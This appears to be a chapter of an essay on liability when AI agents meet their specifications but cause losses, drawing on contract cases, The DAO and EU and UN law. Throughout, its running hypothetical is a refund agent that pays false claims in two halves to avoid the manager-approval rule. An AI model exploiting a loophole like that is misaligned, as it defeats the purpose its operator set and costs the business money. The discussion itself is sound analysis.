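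Sign-off arrangements are harder to transfer. An aircraft maker needs a certificate from an authority that can refuse it, and needs approval again when it changes the design. The operator of an ordinary business agent usually approves its own specification, and the supplier may replace the underlying model several times a year. The operator could borrow the FDA's approach and write down in advance which tests a new model must pass before it handles refunds, but unlike a device manufacturer, it would have no regulator to reject tests that were too easy.

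## Who bears the loss when the specification was met and the result was wrong

Suppose the shop buys its refund agent from a vendor, who supplies a proof that every payment follows the shop's policy. In the first month, the agent pays 25 false claims of $800, each as two refunds of $400, without asking the manager. The shop has lost $20,000 without the agent violating the policy. The owner can try to get the money back from the customers, if she can find them. Whether the vendor owes her anything depends on their agreement and on how the law fills in what they left out.

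### Why contracts work despite their gaps

In economics, a complete contingent contract specifies what happens in every possible situation. Real contracts fall short of this. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise looks complete, but the parties don't intend the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

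Contracts have gaps partly for the same reasons as written policies, but also for others. A court can enforce a term only if somebody can prove what happened, so parties leave out matters that nobody could prove. They may also keep quiet for tactical reasons. For example, a vendor that asks for a clause about split refunds reveals that its agents sometimes split them. Parties may also leave a gap because they expect to know more later, when they can renegotiate or ask a court to decide.

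The law also adds terms the parties never wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room and doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it because she knows she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. American law reads a duty of good faith into every contract, which limits how far one party can use a gap to deprive the other of what it bargained for. English law has no such general duty, but its courts will imply a term if the contract could not work without it.

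Renegotiation is less reliable because the existing contract sets each side's starting position. If the vendor has promised only to enforce the current policy, it can charge heavily to add a cumulative refund limit once the shop depends on the agent.

### The missing institutions

A reward function is a formula that scores an AI system's behaviour during training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat it as an incomplete contract and argue that its gaps are routine and largely unavoidable. For example, a robot that gets points only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A formal policy can also be compared to an incomplete contract.

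Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible would not always work, because the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. A human worker copes by predicting what others would condemn. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can work out a community's norms in a given setting and count likely condemnation against an action. They think writing all the norms into the system is as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

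Language models have since learned much about such norms from text, although the tests of unstated expectations described earlier suggest that agents often fail to apply them. The penalties are harder to replace, because an agent has no wages for a court to take and no career to protect. Its developer can train it to avoid actions that people would condemn, but the developer then decides which actions to penalize and how.

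A court can make the operator or the vendor pay, and either can change the agent. Liability can therefore provide some of the incentive that the fear of dismissal gives the woman with the boxes, provided the loss falls on somebody who can prevent the next one.

The way the shop pays the vendor can also affect how the agent settles claims. Economists have studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. In one example, a garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair encourages them to recommend repairs that customers don't need. A vendor that charges for each claim its agent settles has a similar reason to make the agent generous. A flat monthly fee weakens the incentive to settle claims badly, but also the incentive to settle them quickly.

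### Spearin and the owner's plans

The American construction law rule for work that follows a faulty specification comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Spearin* (1918). The government had hired the contractor Spearin to build a dry dock at the Brooklyn Navy Yard for $757,800. A sewer crossed the site, and the government's plans fixed the position, size and materials of a replacement section. Spearin built the section as the plans required, and the government accepted it.

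About a year later, heavy rain at high tide burst the new section and flooded the excavation. A dam more than five feet high in a connecting sewer had diverted most of the water into Spearin's. The plans showed that sewer as clear, and the officials responsible for the contract had not known about the dam. They knew that the area's sewers sometimes overflowed, but nobody had told Spearin.

Restoring the sewer would have cost an estimated $3,875. Spearin refused to go on unless the government took responsibility for the damage and for the danger of another flood. The government cancelled the contract after 15 months of argument and ended up owing him $141,180.86.

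A builder who agrees to do a job for a fixed price normally bears the cost of unforeseen difficulties. But the court held that a builder who has to follow the owner's plans is not responsible for the consequences of defects in them. By prescribing the sewer in such detail, the government had implicitly promised that a sewer built that way would be adequate. The contract also required Spearin to examine the site and check the plans, but these general clauses did not shift the risk to him, because they did not require him to judge whether the plans would achieve their purpose.

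In the terms used for agents, Spearin's work met the requirements, but the environment model was wrong because it left out the dam. The party that had supplied both the requirements and the model bore the loss.

### MT Højgaard and the promised result

The UK Supreme Court reached a different result in 2017, in a case about a different kind of promise. The contractor MT Højgaard had designed and built the foundations of E.ON's Robin Rigg wind farm under a contract that required it to follow J101, an international standard for offshore wind turbines. One value in a J101 formula was wrong by a factor of about ten, so the formula greatly overestimated the strength of the grouted joints that held the structures together. The joints began to slip, and the repairs cost €26.5 million, according to HFW's *A Supreme judgment that’s fit for purpose* (2017).

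The trial judge found that MT Højgaard had worked with proper skill and followed J101. But the contract's technical requirements also called for foundations that would last 20 years, and these would not. Gowling WLG's *Breach of contract despite absence of negligence* explains that the error in J101 therefore did not excuse the contractor. The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that MT Højgaard had promised only reasonable skill and care. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the trial judge's ruling against the contractor, as the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017) reports.

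The judges were less sure what the 20-year term meant. CMS's *MT Højgaard* describes a narrower reading, under which the contractor had promised a design intended to last 20 years, not that every foundation would last that long. That reading would have allowed for the risk of failure that J101 accepted, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The court did not have to choose, because the design failed on either reading.

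Keating Chambers' *Fitness for Purpose* (2017) says that courts tend to give full effect to a requirement that a product meet agreed criteria. The Supreme Court was prepared to apply this approach even where the customer had specified the design. A contractor who promises both to follow a design and to achieve a result takes the risk that the design can't achieve it.

The two decisions come from different legal systems, but much of the difference between them comes from what each contractor promised. Spearin had to build a sewer of a certain size in a certain place, whereas MT Højgaard had to deliver foundations that would last. It is harder to say who should pay when the customer supplies a rough design and the contractor completes it. In *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (November 2025), Wilson asked the US Supreme Court whether the government's implied promise covers a concept design of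 this kind. A shop that gives its vendor half a page of refund rules and leaves it to fill in the details is in much the same position.

### The operator and the vendor

Compare two promises that the vendor could make to the shop:

- the agent will enforce the attached refund policy;
- the agent will not pay more than $500 on any claim without a manager's approval.

Under the first promise, the reasoning in *Spearin* would leave the shop with the $20,000 loss, because the shop wrote a rule about single payments. Under the second, the reasoning in *MT Højgaard* would make the vendor pay, even though the shop supplied the policy. Neither case concerned software, and other terms in the contract could change who bears the loss. The table shows how the two approaches would probably treat four faults if the contract had no other terms on the subject.

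| What went wrong | Who pays if the vendor promised to enforce the policy | Who pays if the vendor promised the result |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's rule allows an $800 refund in two payments | Shop | Vendor |
| The shop's staff directory still lists Sam as a manager | Shop | Vendor, unless the shop promised accurate records |
| The vendor's translation reverses the exception for defective goods | Vendor | Vendor |
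| The monitor has a bug and misses a payment | Vendor | Vendor |

A proof of conformance is valuable to the vendor under the first promise because it shows the vendor did what it agreed to do. Under the second, the proof may make a loss less likely, but it is no defence once the loss has happened.

The vendor might try to make the shop responsible for the third fault by having the owner sign the formal rules. The experiments on reviewing assertions suggest that she could easily sign a wrong one, so her signature would be weak evidence that the rule was right, though it might still decide who pays. She could argue by analogy from *Spearin*, where the court refused to treat a general duty to check plans as a guarantee that they would work.

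Each promise has a reasonable case behind it. The owner knows what she wants and can change the policy whenever she likes, so making her responsible for it encourages her to think it through. But a vendor that serves hundreds of shops has probably seen split refunds many times, while she may never have heard of them. As a sensible compromise, the vendor could promise specific results that software can check, such as the total paid on a claim, and warn the shop about loopholes it has seen elsewhere. A careful vendor would not promise that the agent will always treat customers as the owner would wish.

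### Trades at 250 times the market price

Agents can also make contracts with other programs, and nobody may notice a bad one until it is complete. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned a set of such trades in the cryptocurrencies bitcoin and ether. They came about as follows:

1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine, which ran a trading platform, changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to its own trading program. The program had supplied most of the platform's orders, and it stopped placing new ones.
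2. By 19 April few orders remained. The platform's software wrongly concluded that two customers might not be able to repay ether they had borrowed, and began buying ether for them at the best price available.
3. Another trader, B2C2, had a program that normally based its prices on the orders on the platform. When there were too few, it fell back on a preset price of 10 bitcoin for one ether.
4. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. In 13 trades, B2C2's program sold about 309 ether, worth some 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin.

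Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a completed order as "irreversible". A risk notice on its website reserved a right to cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but the court found that the contract did not give Quoine that right.

Quoine also argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake. The majority answered that all the programs had run as programmed. The buyers had been mistaken about how the platform would behave, but not about the terms of the trades, and under Singapore's common law that mistake was not enough to void them.

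The judges also considered what B2C2 had known, in case they were wrong about this. Its program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output, and no person at B2C2 knew about the trades as they happened. The majority therefore asked whether the programmer had known, or should have known, that only somebody making a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake. He had chosen the preset price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. He had not foreseen this chain of events, so the trades stood and Quoine was liable for breach of contract.

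Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought a court should be able to undo such trades. Any human trader would have seen immediately that something had gone badly wrong. B2C2's own programmer evidently did, because he emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major Quoine database breakdown". In Mance's view, the law should not enforce a trade when both sides recognise a fundamental mistake as soon as they see it, provided the trade is easy to reverse and nobody else has relied on it.

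Mance's approach is closer to common sense, but the majority's is easier to apply. Traders who let programs deal for them give up the chance to review each trade first, and they need to know whether a completed trade will stand. The result was also less harsh than the price suggests, because the loss fell on Quoine, whose mistake had led to the trades and which could have written an effective right of cancellation into its terms.

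The majority's test suits formal policies better than language models. A Cedar policy is deterministic, so a court could ask what its author expected a rule to do. A language model can answer the same message differently on different occasions, and no programmer chose the particular offer it makes. The court also counted knowledge gained after programming, up to the moment of the contract. An operator would therefore be in a weaker position than B2C2 if it learned that another company's agent was selling stock at a hundredth of its value and left its own agent buying.

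### The DAO

The investors in The DAO tried to avoid disputes about meaning by making a program their agreement. The DAO was an investment fund on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run programs as well as record payments. Its rules were in a smart contract, a program that holds money and pays it out automatically. According to the DAO Wiki, investors could use their tokens only under the terms of that code and had no additional rights. Yet the notes published with the code described the word "contract" as a programming convention, not a legal term.

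The fund raised more than $150 million in 2016. Its code let investors withdraw their share, but sent the money before reducing their recorded balance. If an investor with a balance of 100 withdrew 100, the investor's own program could respond to the payment by requesting another withdrawal. The recorded balance would still be 100, so the code would pay again.

On 17 June somebody used this flaw to take about a third of the money. The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* puts the amount at nearly four million ether, then worth about $50 million. If the code was the whole agreement, the attacker had done only what it allowed. An anonymous letter, supposedly from the attacker, made this argument.

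Most of Ethereum's users rejected it. They adopted a new version of the blockchain's software that moved the ether to a recovery address, and according to LexBlog, token holders who accepted the change could get their ether back. A minority thought nobody should rewrite the record and kept using the old version, now called Ethereum Classic. The investors had evidently relied on an unwritten term that nobody could withdraw the same money twice, and most users were willing to enforce it.

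The SEC investigated The DAO even though its code had been called the agreement. The resulting report (SEC, 2017) warned that US securities law applies to such organisations, and that whether something is a security depends on economic reality, not on the technology or terminology. An operator and a vendor can still agree that a formal policy takes priority over its English version. This would settle which text to follow, but they would have to expect a court to interpret the agreement.

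### What the UN model law does with unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that works on international trade law, adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It is a template for national legislation, so it has no force until a country enacts it. It covers deterministic systems and systems whose output can vary, such as language models.

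Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to attribute a system's actions. Otherwise, an action is attributed to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. If the shop's purchasing agent orders 10,000 kettles instead of 100, the shop placed the order and can't blame the software. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024. Air Canada's customer-service chatbot had wrongly told a bereaved passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, and the tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

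Article 8 then offers a limited escape. The other party may not rely on an action if both of these conditions hold:

- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the first party did not expect it.

A supplier that has sold the shop 100 kettles a month for years should probably realise that an order for 10,000 is a mistake, so the shop could refuse them. If the agent ordered 130, the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake, and the shop would have to pay.

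According to the guide, Article 8 applies even when a system is "operating as designed", so proving that the system met its specification would not prevent the shop from disowning the order. But the article is optional, even for countries that adopt the rest of the law, because some of the drafters thought that existing rules on mistake were enough. The parties can also agree to exclude it.

It is unclear whether Article 8 would have changed the result in *Quoine*. A person at B2C2 who saw the price would have known that the buyers didn't expect it, but nobody was looking. The drafters considered adding a rule about how to judge a party's state of mind when a machine acts for it, but left the question to judges. Quoine's term making trades irreversible might also have counted as an agreement to exclude the article.

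The model law does not cover the shop's relationship with the company that supplied the agent. If the shop has to pay for the kettles, its claim against that company depends on their contract and on other law.

### Defective products in the European Union

Some liability does not depend on a contract. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, whether or not they were careless, and explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A 1985 directive still covers earlier products.

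A product is defective if it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect", or that the law requires. A product that meets its maker's specification can therefore still be defective. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the intended users and the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

Suppose a company sells an assistant that tidies home computers by deleting large files that nobody has opened for two years, and the company has proved that the assistant never deletes anything else. The assistant deletes a family's only copy of a wedding video. The proof may show that the software did not malfunction, but a court could still decide that people are entitled to a warning before a program permanently deletes something they may value.

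The directive covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work, and the loss of data that people don't use professionally. It compensates only harm to individuals. It therefore doesn't cover the shop's $20,000 loss, or the disappointment of a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses.

Following instructions is a defence in a few cases. A manufacturer is not liable if the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements, but its own specification is not a legal requirement. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or the instructions of its manufacturer. This resembles the rule in *Spearin*. If a robot maker gives a software company a faulty safety policy, and the company supplies a monitor that enforces it perfectly, an injured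 person would have to claim against the robot maker.

A claimant normally has to prove that the product was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused the damage. But a court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. It must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The manufacturer may try to rebut these presumptions, and a formal proof could help.

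No contract can remove or limit this liability towards the injured person, but companies can agree among themselves who finally pays. For instance, a manufacturer that uses a small software firm's component can agree not to recover the cost from that firm.

### Writing the gap into an agent's contract

For purely financial losses between businesses, such as the shop's $20,000, the contract matters most. Standard wording for automated dealings is still being drafted. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) proposes terms, but the European Law Institute had not approved them when the seventh version appeared in May. Meanwhile, the shop and its vendor can adapt terms common in other software and service contracts.

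The shop could withhold payment until the agent passes acceptance tests, an agreed list of cases. If the list includes an $800 claim paid in two halves, the shop will find the loophole while it is still easy to fix. If it doesn't, the vendor may later argue that the shop accepted the agent as it was. The contract should therefore state whether passing the tests ends the vendor's responsibility for faults the tests could not reveal.

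A cap of $3,000 a day on all unapproved refunds would limit the loss from them to $90,000 in a 30-day month, though it would not decide who is responsible for a bad refund. A runtime monitor that tracks earlier payments can enforce the cap, and a vendor can safely promise a result that software can check.

If a manager approves a payment, the vendor can argue that the shop chose to make it. An approval clause can therefore give the shop more responsibility for payments than control over them. The testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands, and a busy manager may not do much better. The shop could accept responsibility only for payments approved after the agent showed the manager the relevant facts, such as an earlier refund on the same claim.

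**Indemnities and caps.** An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses, usually from claims by outsiders. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic included an indemnity for certain copyright claims, which would not cover split refunds. The terms made customers responsible for judging whether the output suited their purpose, and generally capped liability at the fees from the previous 12 months. If the shop paid its vendor $600 a month on similar terms, it could recover at most $7,200 of its $20,000 loss, even if the vendor was at fault.

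**Insurance.** Insurers have begun both to cover AI losses and to exclude them. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began offering cover, through insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI systems that perform worse than expected. From January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, offered them optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. A policy that compares an agent's performance with its initial test results would suit a model that deteriorates after an update, but it might pay nothing for the split refunds, because the agent would have split them from the first day.

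The contract also needs a way to handle omissions nobody has foreseen. It could require whichever side finds a loophole to tell the other within a day, and let either side switch the agent to manual approval until they agree on a new rule. The shop might then bear the losses up to the day it reports the split refunds, and the vendor might bear any that occur more than a week after the report.
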